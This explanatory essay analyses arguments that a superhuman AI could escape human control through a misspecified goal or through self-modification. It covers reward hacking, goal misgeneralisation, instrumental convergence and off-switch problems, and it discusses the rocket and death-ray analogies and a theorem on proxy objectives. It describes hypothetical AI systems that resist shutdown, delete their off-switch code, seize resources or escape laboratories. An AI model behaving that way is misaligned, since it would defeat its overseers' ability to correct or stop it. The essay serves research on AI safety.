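# How a superhuman AI could escape human control through a misspecified goal or self-modification

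## The argument and the terms it uses

A superhuman AI is much more capable than the best humans in domains that confer power, such as research, strategy or hacking. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that such a system could cause a catastrophe by very skilfully pursuing a goal different from the one its designers had in mind, even if it worked properly and was not hostile to anyone. Dewey (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, defined the control problem as the problem of understanding and managing these kinds of risks.

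The worry is older than computers. In the myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), writers had applied the idea to AI by 1947, in the story *With Folded Hands*. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, uses Midas's name for what may happen when someone gives an advanced AI a careless prompt.

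### The argument in steps

1. The designers have an *intended goal*: what they want the system to bring about, including wishes they never wrote down. What they give the system is a *specification*, which may consist of code, a reward function (a rule that awards points for outcomes), human ratings, or written principles and instructions. Somewhere the specification and the intended goal differ.
2. The system searches for outcomes that score well on the specification. The more capable it is, the more outcomes lie within its reach, and some of them score well just where the specification and the intended goal diverge.
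3. Resources and continued operation help with nearly every goal. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to secure them, and they double as means of resisting correction.
4. People lose control. They can no longer correct, redirect or stop the system, so nobody can repair the error in step 1.

The same outcome is possible even if the designers get step 1 right. *Self-modification* is when a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), memory or objective, or builds its successor. Any such change may shift what the system pursues, so a system that began with an acceptable goal can enter step 2 with a different one. The system does not have to rebel for this to happen. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2017) pointed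 out that a program that rewrites its own objectives does so by executing the code people originally wrote.

### The terms, with everyday examples

Suppose two parents want their daughter to love books, and promise her a pound for each one she finishes. Her love of books is the intended goal, and the promise is the specification. The number of books she finishes is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the specification and the intended goal. Here, the promise doesn't cover whether she enjoys or understands the books. If she races through her baby brother's picture books for the money, she is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

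*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The number of books a child finished was a fair sign of a keen reader until money was offered for each one. Mathematicians have since given the law several formal versions. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. At ten pounds a book, the girl would search harder for short ones. *Capability* is how well a system can bring about outcomes across a range of tasks. A teenager who can forge a library record has options that a six-year-old lacks. A chess app on a phone is already *superhuman* at chess alone, where it beats every grandmaster. A superhuman AI would have that kind of lead in fields that bring power over people.

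A chess club can illustrate the terms for change over time. When its members vote to amend the club's rules, the club modifies itself. If ten years of small, sensible amendments lead to a club where people mostly play cards, the club has undergone *goal drift*, a gradual movement of effective goals away from the starting ones. A founder might add a clause forbidding any change to the club's purpose. The equivalent in an AI system is *goal preservation*, a tendency to keep its present goals unchanged because changing them would defeat those goals.

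*Corrigibility* is a system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct, retrain or shut it down. An employee shows it when her manager cancels her project and she hands over the files instead of finishing the work at night. *Loss of control* means that the people responsible for a system can no longer enforce their decisions about it. A club's committee is in this position if the manager it hired holds the only keys and the only access to the bank account, because it can vote to dismiss him but can't enforce the vote.

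### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom illustrated the argument with two deliberately simple scenarios, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed) retold in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into paperclips, and then larger and larger parts of the observable universe. In the second, an AI has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. It turns the Solar System, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged for computation.

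Both examples predate the book. Bostrom used the paperclip example in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Riemann hypothesis example may have come from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, according to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate.

Both machines harm people because human bodies contain atoms that are useful for making paperclips and computers, not out of malice. Nor does either machine misunderstand its instructions. Open Philanthropy stressed that the danger lies in intense pursuit of a "precise (but flawed)" goal, not in a very intelligent system getting people's wishes wrong. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which achieves this by manipulating their facial muscles. Smiles here are a proxy for happiness, as in the LessWrong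 wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*. Such an AI could know what its programmers meant, but that knowledge would not change its goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, places almost no limit in principle on what its final goals can be. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily reject making paperclips as a silly goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Under this definition, the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, because a system might plan superbly without grasping them. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also presented the thesis as a claim about what is logically possible,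 not about how easily engineers could give a system a particular goal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, objected that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. His second point is very close to the orthogonality thesis. His objection applies to stories in which machines want dominance for its own sake, but not to a system that acquires power only as a means to another goal.

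### Why resources and survival help with most goals

That case rests on what Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to open a bakery and to someone who wants to climb mountains. Survival is useful in the same way. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival. For similar reasons, it will tend to preserve its present goals. Dewey argued that a system could also do many tasks better by taking control of physical resources that people would prefer to use in other ways.

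Soares argued that modest goals can be open-ended too, not only greedy ones like those in the two scenarios. His example was the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and chooses actions to maximize its expected score. The expected score is then the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom puts that at 99.9%, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another hundred buckets would raise the probability to 99.99%, they would add 0.0009 to the expected score. Nothing else affects the score, so the broom has no reason not to fetch them. An agent with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could likewise keep raising its expected score, because it can always check again that there are ten.

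The workshop floods because of what the score leaves out. Soares quotes a general version of this point from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook: if the objective depends on only some of the variables a system can influence, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

This does not hold for every goal. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons, aversion to risk, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, all of which make large investments in resources less attractive. Readers in the discussion below it proposed limits on energy or computing time. One objected that people do not maximise but settle for an answer that is good enough, and that a sensibly designed machine would do the same. If developers can build highly capable systems of that kind, and keep them that way, step 3 is much weaker. The instrumental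 argument is strongest for a system that maximises without limit over a long period.

Such a system also has a reason to avoid the off switch, because a switched-off broom cannot fill a cauldron. Soares set three conditions for a satisfactory switch. The operator must be able to change the system from its normal objective to a "suspend" objective, the system must have no incentive to influence which of the two applies, and it must have an incentive to keep the switch working. By 2017 neither he nor anyone he knew of had met all three at once. One attempt gives the system the same expected score whether or not the operator presses the button. The system then has no reason to interfere with the button or to keep it working. It behaves as if the chance of a press were zero, so it would approve an update to itself that deletes the button's code as unused.

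### The actual proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. In a thought experiment about misspecified goals, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the Solar System into computing hardware, which did not happen here.

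This does not refute Bostrom's scenario, which concerns an agent that has the answer as its final goal, maximises its certainty of that answer without limit, and has the means to seize whatever would help. Claude was working on a task a person had set and was steering. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays *Quanta Magazine*'s account of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Long before this, Open Philanthropy had also called the two specific scenarios unlikely and presented them only to illustrate a general kind of failure.

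Commentators disagree about whether the proof strengthens or weakens the wider argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", arguing that the methods that produced the proof should also work for anything else that can be tested, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this might be right, but also that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, was reassured that a superhuman mathematician could be left unsupervised on a computer for weeks without breaking into a university's network to look for a solution. That is some evidence that great mathematical ability does not automatically lead to open-ended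 resource-seeking, but it comes from one model on one job, with an expert involved throughout. A commenter replied that the kind of alignment Snider praised might still fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong motive to defeat it.

### What "specify" means for a system that people train

Bostrom's machines come with a final goal already installed, like a line in a program. Developers of today's leading systems instead train a neural network, using an automatic procedure called gradient descent to adjust its weights little by little so that its outputs score better on some measure. For a chatbot, the measure is at first how well the network predicts text. Later training uses human ratings of its answers, automatic checks (such as whether a program it wrote runs) and, at some companies, written principles. Once the system is in use, businesses and users add instructions in ordinary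 language.

The specification for such a system is all of this together, and it may be inconsistent. Training rewards behaviour, so if the network ends up with anything that can properly be called a goal, that goal is a by-product of the adjustments made in training, and the developers cannot simply look it up.

The specification may differ from the intended goal, and the goal the system learns may differ from the specification. In the second failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the specified one elsewhere. Similarly, a commuter might learn to find the exit of her home station by following the crowd. This works there every morning, but at a larger station the same habit takes her to another platform. Nobody gave her a wrong instruction, and no one watching her at home could have told whether she had learned to find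 the exit or to follow the crowd.

Soares expected that a system trained as a black box would, by default, end up with a goal that correlates strongly with the training objective in the training environment but diverges sharply from it in some new environments or when many more options become available. He supported this with an analogy to natural selection, which "trained" human brains only for genetic fitness but produced creatures who care about love, justice and good food, and who use birth control. This single case shows that such a divergence can happen, but natural selection is quite unlike gradient descent, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens in AI systems.

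Misspecification and goal misgeneralisation differ in whether the bad outcome would score well on the specification. The universe of paperclips would get the highest score, so the designers asked for the wrong thing, which is misspecification. In goal misgeneralisation, the outcome would score badly, but the system brings it about anyway because it learned a different goal. The popular description of the danger, an AI that does "exactly what the programmers specified", therefore fits only misspecification. A more careful specification may not prevent goal misgeneralisation if the training cases still don't distinguish the learned goal from the specified one.

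The test can be hard to apply. A reward function written in code scores every situation it covers, but human ratings exist only for the answers that people rated. For behaviour in a quite new situation, there may be no fact about how it would have scored, so people can reasonably describe the same failure either way.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Most authors define loss of control by what people can no longer do to the AI. Somani and colleagues (2025) describe situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Step 4 of the argument uses the term in this sense.

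Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complained that such definitions never say what control is. They start from people's goals: by their definition, people are in control if they can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and can count on achieving them. They list four requirements, all of which must be met. A family heating its house can illustrate them. First, the family must be able to choose a temperature and change its mind. Second, it needs a working control loop that repeatedly senses the temperature, decides what to do and acts. Third, it needs "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with disturbances, such as a boiler that can cope with a very cold night. Fourth, the parts of the system must work toward sufficiently similar ends, which they do not if the air conditioning is on as well.

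A case can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Suppose automated ordering software disrupts a country's food supply, and engineers could switch it off at any time. Oversight of the AI is intact and no AI has gained control, yet people have lost some control in the sense that Chin and colleagues intend. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. Conversely, an AI might escape all supervision and then do nothing that interferes with anyone's goals. Control is also a matter of degree under the 2026 definition, because one group may be in control where another is not, and a person can lose control of a detail while keeping control of the whole.

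Neither definition requires the loss to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "permanent human disempowerment" only when humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. To show that step 4 leads to a catastrophe on that scale, one must also explain why recovery fails.

### Which premises are empirical and which conceptual

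An outline of Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and "superpower" (the means to bring any resources on Earth under control) as separate premises. They also differ in kind, since one can assess some parts of the argument by examining definitions and logic, while others are claims about the systems people actually build.

| Premise | Kind | What would count for or against it |
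|---|---|---|
| Great intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Conceptual | Argument about what intelligence involves |
| For an agent that maximises without limit, more resources and longer operation usually raise the expected score | Conceptual, and conditional on there being such an agent | Decision theory |
| Specifications differ from intended goals in ways that matter | Empirical | Experiments and incidents |
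| Trained systems pursue goals across many domains, and without limit | Empirical | Study of their behaviour and inner workings |
| AI gets far ahead of people in domains that confer power | Empirical | Capability measurements |
| Safeguards fail before people can correct the error | Empirical | Tests of oversight, incidents |
| Self-modification moves goals away from the original ones | Mixed | Theory for idealised agents, experiments for real ones |

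The conceptual premises are better defended than the others, but they establish less than readers sometimes suppose. Orthogonality implies that a superhuman AI could have the goal of making paperclips, but not that such an AI is likely. Instrumental convergence describes what a certain kind of agent has reason to do, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that whether a given system behaves that way depends on the system and its constraints.

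Open Philanthropy, which took the risk seriously enough to consider funding work on it, doubted several of the argument's empirical premises. Narrower systems, or tools that do not act as agents, might come first and change the situation. A system with a flawed objective might set its own reward signal to the maximum, which would make it useless but not necessarily dangerous. The speed of progress was also uncertain. Chess programs, for example, took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

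Recent AI progress, however, has surprised forecasters by its speed. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that days before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. This supports the premise about capability, but not the premises in the rows about goals or safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own argument, and exceptional performance on a cognitive task is evidence for only one of those steps.

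## The comparison with momentum and aiming

People who think that greater capability makes a flawed goal more dangerous often compare a capable AI to a heavy or fast-moving object. The comparison combines two claims: the same error of aim does more harm when there is more power behind it, and a heavier or faster object is harder to stop or turn.

Either claim can be true without the other. A chainsaw can do terrible damage if it slips, but it stops soon after the user releases the trigger. A loaded oil tanker takes kilometres to stop, but that poses little danger on an empty ocean. The argument for catastrophe needs both claims, because a powerful system with a flawed goal is much less dangerous if people can stop it in time.

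It is unclear who first made the momentum comparison, but writers on AI have used related images, mostly of cars, rockets and beams, since at least 1960.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an object travels in a straight line and its aim is off by an angle θ. After a distance *d*, it misses by *d* × tan θ. An error of one degree gives a miss of 1.7 metres at 100 metres. At the Moon's average distance of about 384,400 km, it gives a miss of about 6,700 km, nearly four times the Moon's radius. To hit the Moon at all, the line would have to be accurate to about a quarter of a degree. (Real flights to the Moon follow curves, because gravity bends their path.)

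Power does not appear in this formula, so a weak throw and a strong throw with the same aiming error miss by the same amount at the same distance. But the strong throw goes further, so it can miss by more, and it arrives with more energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

Momentum is mass times velocity. A constant braking force *F* stops an object of mass *m* and speed *v* in a time of *mv*/*F*, over a distance of *mv*²/2*F*. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the stopping time and quadruples the stopping distance. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. The same brief sideways push changes an object's direction about half as much if the object has twice the momentum.

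A driver also has to notice the danger before braking. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) illustrates a worry about AI with the point that even perfect brakes are no help during this reaction time. A driver who takes one second to react travels another 14 metres at 50 km/h, or 28 metres at 100 km/h, before braking.

Small corrections are enough if they come early. If we ignore gravity, a spacecraft on course to miss its target by 6,700 km can correct this 60 hours before arrival by changing its sideways speed by about 31 metres per second. With six hours left, it needs a change ten times as large.

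### What the quantities stand for in AI

| In the physics | In AI | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of error | Difference between the goal a system pursues and the intended goal | No |
| Distance travelled | How much the system does before anyone corrects it | Partly: one can count hours or actions, but not how much they matter |
| Mass and speed | Capability | Partly: tests cover particular tasks, without a common unit |
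| Reaction time | Time people take to notice an error and decide what to do | Yes, in seconds or days |
| Braking force | Means of stopping or redirecting the system, such as off switches and retraining | No |
| Damage on impact | Harm to people | Partly: one can count deaths and money, but not every kind of loss |

The most serious gap in the comparison is that there is no way to measure how many degrees off an AI's goal is. Two goals may lead to the same action in almost every ordinary case and opposite actions in one unusual case that matters enormously, so it is unclear whether to call the difference between them small. How close an AI's goal must be to the intended one also depends on how fragile human values are.

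An engineer can increase an object's speed without changing its direction, but an AI's capability may not be separable from its aim in this way. A more capable system may understand better what people want, which helps if it is trying to do what they want. It may also find ways of scoring well that a weaker system would never find. Researchers would need experiments to determine which effect is larger.

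The word "momentum" is also misleading because a moving object keeps moving unless something acts on it, whereas a computer stops when it loses power. Anyone who claims that an AI would be hard to stop therefore needs to give a reason other than inertia. The AI might act faster than people can notice, do things that nobody can undo, have copied itself to other computers, or resist being switched off. People might also depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause a disaster, as it might if the AI ran a power grid. These problems call for different remedies. Faster monitoring, for example, would help with an AI that acts too quickly, but not with one that a country cannot do without.

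AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI may also shorten the reaction time, because it is likely to speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new risks. The ratio between the two speeds is then what matters. Another of its counterarguments is that the worry about speed would apply to many technologies, and it is not clear that it distinguishes the dangerous ones.

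### Wiener's warning about fast machines

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a version of the correction claim. He rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. A machine can act faster than people can follow without being more intelligent than they are, and it may have finished by the time they understand what it is doing. He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before its driver can react.

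His evidence from real machines was modest. Checkers programs could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. This showed that a machine could outdo its maker at a task, which many people at the time denied, but not that it could escape human control outside the game.

Wiener also distinguished the power to correct a machine from the information needed to use that power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have a working off switch but learn too late that he needs to press it. This can happen even when the machine is not fast, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

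Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The less people can correct later, the more accurate the specification has to be. This is the most useful idea in the comparison, and it does not rely on any image of a moving object. Wiener applied it to machines that learn to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, such a machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

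A later LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarked that such passages overlap strongly with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

### Rockets, and not knowing how to aim

The rocket comparison is about people who have chosen a purpose for a machine but don't know how to give it that purpose, whereas Wiener was concerned with people who give it the wrong one. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Soares (2016) credited the idea to Yudkowsky and imagined people who learn to fly before they have calculus or a good theory of how planets and moons move. They might build a rocket powerful enough to leave the Earth and choose a landing site on the Moon, but still have no idea how to get the rocket there.

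For AI, Soares proposed a test that leaves out the difficulty of choosing a good goal. Suppose people had an incredibly powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money. If they could program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible, he thought, they would have completed a large share of the work on aiming AI, because hitting any chosen target reliably is most of the problem and hitting a particular good one is a smaller further step.

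Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the dialogue, newspapers report fears that evil spirits will possess "spaceplanes". Beth, a researcher, worries instead that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. She and her colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth replies that anyone who knew how to reach the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

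This is a stronger claim than the one about momentum. Better instruments would reduce a one-degree error, because the method basically works. In Beth's world, the method itself is wrong, and she puts its chance of success at roughly zero. If AI developers are in Beth's position, making the specification a little more precise will not help much. The dialogue makes this possibility easier to understand by describing it in terms of something readers already know how to do, but it does not try to show that developers are in that position.

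Alfonso also objects that the pilot can steer on the way. Beth accepts that a real flight needs steering, because nobody can predict the winds. But she fears that the steering fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough, so that a pilot could make small adjustments but not correct a bad course.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point about space probes in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of his 2016 talk. Engineers can send software updates to a probe, but if a fault stops it from receiving them, they have lost it. He also doubted that testing a weaker AI would show how a stronger one will behave. Someone who draws balls from one barrel can estimate the mix of colours in that barrel but not in a second one, and he compared an AI becoming more intelligent to switching to the second barrel.

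### The death ray

*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, another LessWrong post, is closer to the momentum comparison because it describes small errors with enormous power behind them. In its story, an engineer works for an eccentric man with a volcano lair who wants to blow up Jupiter. The weapon is a crystal that emits a beam when something strikes it. The engineer has to fire the beam from a cavern under the volcano, through a tunnel, without it touching the walls.

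The beam's power rises extremely fast with the force of the blow, and its direction also depends on that force, in a way that looks random. The engineer practises at low power until he can predict the direction at the next setting with 97% confidence. At full power, the beam is slightly off, grazes the tunnel and destroys the Earth. He then tries one safeguard after another:

- An off switch fails because the engineer is dead before he can see that the beam has gone astray.
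- A very fast system for re-aiming the crystal fails because a fraction of a second in the wrong direction is enough.
- Several beams, set up so that their errors cancel out, do not cancel out perfectly.
- A weaker beam, which he does know how to aim, reaches Jupiter but fails to destroy it.

The story adds two things to the simple picture of a missed target. First, aim that works at low power may not work at high power, as with Yudkowsky's second barrel. Second, the power that makes the weapon useful also makes the error fatal, so the engineer cannot choose a setting that is both safe and useful. He has the crystal exorcised, but this changes nothing because the crystal was never malicious.

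These safeguards all fail because of how the story is set up. The beam destroys the planet if it touches anything, and the employer insists on firing it from underground, even though firing it from space would be less likely to hit something important. Real engineers would try hard to change those conditions. The post is meant for readers who already accept the premise, and it states that nothing in it proves the analogy valid. It also acknowledges that someone might reasonably deny that a little misalignment would destroy the world, or that intelligence is as powerful as the analogy assumes.

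One commenter objected that an AI without a will of its own would be far safer, since people could move slowly and build in points where it must stop. Another replied that a sufficiently powerful optimisation process kills people anyway. Who is right depends on whether the system does its damage in one burst, as the beam does, or in steps that someone can inspect.

### The objection from correction in flight

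Beth is right that fins wouldn't work in space, since they steer by pushing against air. But spacecraft can steer with gas jets and small rocket engines, which don't need air. Time's *Toward the Moon* describes how controllers corrected the course of Ranger 6, an American Moon probe launched in 1964. On their signal, gas jets turned the spacecraft to the right angle and an engine fired for 69 seconds, adding 92 miles per hour (about 150 km/h) to its speed. Thirteen hours later, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that the probe would hit the Moon's Sea of Tranquillity. Spaceflight therefore does not depend on perfect aim at launch, and AI may not either, since developers routinely observe, retrain and replace AI systems.

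The mechanism meant to correct errors can also be misspecified. Ranger 3, launched in January 1962, left the Earth too fast because of a fault in its launch rocket's guidance system. Controllers sent a course change, but the ground computer and the spacecraft's computer used opposite signs for part of the code, so the spacecraft followed its instructions but performed the mirror image of the intended manoeuvre. Tests before launch had checked the size and polarity of the commands but not their meaning. According to NASA, the probe missed the Moon by about 36,793 km, more than five times the miss from a one-degree error.

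But the engineers found the fault within about 40 hours and later flew other probes. Rocketry has advanced largely through such failures. Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, discussed a SpaceX rocket that blew up before reaching orbit. The explosion damaged some property but, as far as he had heard, hurt nobody, and the company would try again after repairing the launch pad. If AI failures do no more harm than this, developers can learn from them in the same way.

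Neural networks also tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or join parts of different networks together. They can train copies of a network on separate tasks and add up the resulting changes to its weights, which often produces one network that is good at several of the tasks. Doubling the size of a network usually makes it work better, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks without redesigning the rest would probably make the rocket fail. These differences are a reason to doubt that intuitions about fragile machines apply to AI.

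These results are a weaker reason to doubt the claim about aim, because they concern whether the network still performs its tasks, which corresponds to whether the rocket still flies. A sturdy rocket may still miss the Moon if someone doubles one of the numbers used to navigate. Evidence that AI is forgiving in this respect would have to show that a network's goals, and not only its skills, survive such changes.

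### When correction would fail

Defenders of the comparison reply that correction works for rockets because a rocket doesn't resist its own thrusters and people can build another if they lose one. They argue that these conditions might not hold for a superhuman AI.

A superhuman AI might resist correction for the same reason Soares's enchanted broom would avoid its off switch. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky compared this with cryptography, where designers have to assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for a way in. An AI is not an opponent if everything goes right, but after certain errors it might search for ways around its safeguards. The error would then damage the means of correcting it. Under Newton's equations, by contrast, a car's brakes work just as well when the car is badly aimed.

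The point about irreversibility holds even if the AI does not resist correction. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is the source of the phrase "first critical try", meaning the first time people operate an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if they have got its goals wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in a review that the book divides history into the time before an AI is able to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and the time after. People can test their methods only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. By contrast, engineers who fail to land a spacecraft on Mars lose some years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but can try again.

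Developers could plan to detect a misaligned system early and switch it off before it can escape. Adler answers that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn, because it seems to him that some such scheme should be able to add a margin of safety, but he would not want to bet on it with such high stakes. His hesitation seems right. Relying on detection still requires a safeguard to work the first time, but several safeguards that fail for different reasons are less likely to all fail than any single one is. Developers can also practise detection on weaker systems, provided that what they learn carries over.

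*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes conditions under which the idea of a first critical try would not really apply. Making a superintelligence corrigible might not be very difficult. Progress might also be slow enough for developers to test their methods on weaker systems and find that the results hold for stronger ones. Neither condition is absurd, and Beth's position is much less plausible if both hold. Yudkowsky noted that people dispute rapid gains in capability more than any other part of his case, but he thought that most of the disasters he described did not depend on them.

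People also disagree about how bad an uncorrected failure would be. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully agrees that an AI system is likely at some point to escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that the damage would extend to human extinction, partly because he doubts that such high intelligence makes so much difference. In his view, an escaped AI is like a rocket that falls on a town, which would be terrible but would leave people able to learn from it.

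### Accurate aim and the danger of power itself

All these images treat missing the target as the danger and hitting it as success. Beth argues that the chance of a Moon landing is practically the same whether Google, the United States or North Korea launches the rocket, since none of them can aim it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue system getting out of control. The man in the volcano lair would still own a death ray if his engineer learned to aim it perfectly. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. His argument does not refute either claim in the momentum comparison, but it implies that better aim could leave a large part of the risk in place.

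The comparison clarifies what people disagree about: how large the error is, how quickly its effects grow, how soon anyone would notice, and whether they could still act. But it doesn't resolve these disagreements. Two people can accept the same formulas for braking and still disagree about whether a car will stop in time, because one assumes a clear road and good brakes and the other assumes a wall ten metres ahead. They have to check the road and the brakes to find out who is right.

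## Mathematical results on pursuing a flawed objective

Soares's enchanted broom floods the workshop because its score leaves things out. Russell (2014) stated the general point mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, writing that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

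Suppose a delivery firm's planning software minimises the minutes per delivery, and its objective omits the drivers' rest breaks. If cutting each break saves even a second, the software cuts them all, because the objective gives no weight to rest. The objective also omits the colour of the vans, but colour doesn't affect delivery times, so minimising them doesn't require changing it. Russell's "often" therefore covers the cases where the omitted variables compete with those in the objective.

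The broom also showed that a modest goal can be open-ended. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives this for an AI with a target of 15 widgets. Suppose that random events disturb production and that the AI loses points equal to the square of the difference between its output and 15. Its expected loss is then the variance of its output plus the square of the gap between its average output and 15. If output is 14 half the time and 16 the other half, the average is exactly 15 but the AI still loses one point on average. If output varies between 14.9 and 15.1 instead, the loss falls to 0.01. The AI can always reduce the variance a little more by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. The target therefore keeps output moderate but rewards the AI for pushing variance as low as possible. These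 gains soon become tiny, however, so even a small penalty for using resources would outweigh them, provided the designers included one.

### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out is bound to do harm. Their model has a person, a robot and a world with these features:

- The person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Her true utility *U* rises continuously with every attribute.
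- Resources are limited. Once the robot has used them all, it can only increase one attribute by reducing another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The person gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than *L* attributes, because nobody can list everything she cares about. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

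The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final. This outcome need not be terrible, because life with those attributes at their minimum may be tolerable.

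The main theorem gives the condition under which pursuing a flawed proxy ends terribly. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if the floor of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. This holds for every proxy of the kind described, and for every method the robot might use, if and only if the person's preferences and the resource limits meet a condition called compactness. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

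The proof considers all possible worlds that are at least as good as the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that one of these worlds has the highest proxy score. From that world, the robot can raise the score further by sacrificing a little of an attribute the proxy omits. The highest scores therefore lie outside this set of worlds, and a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the set.

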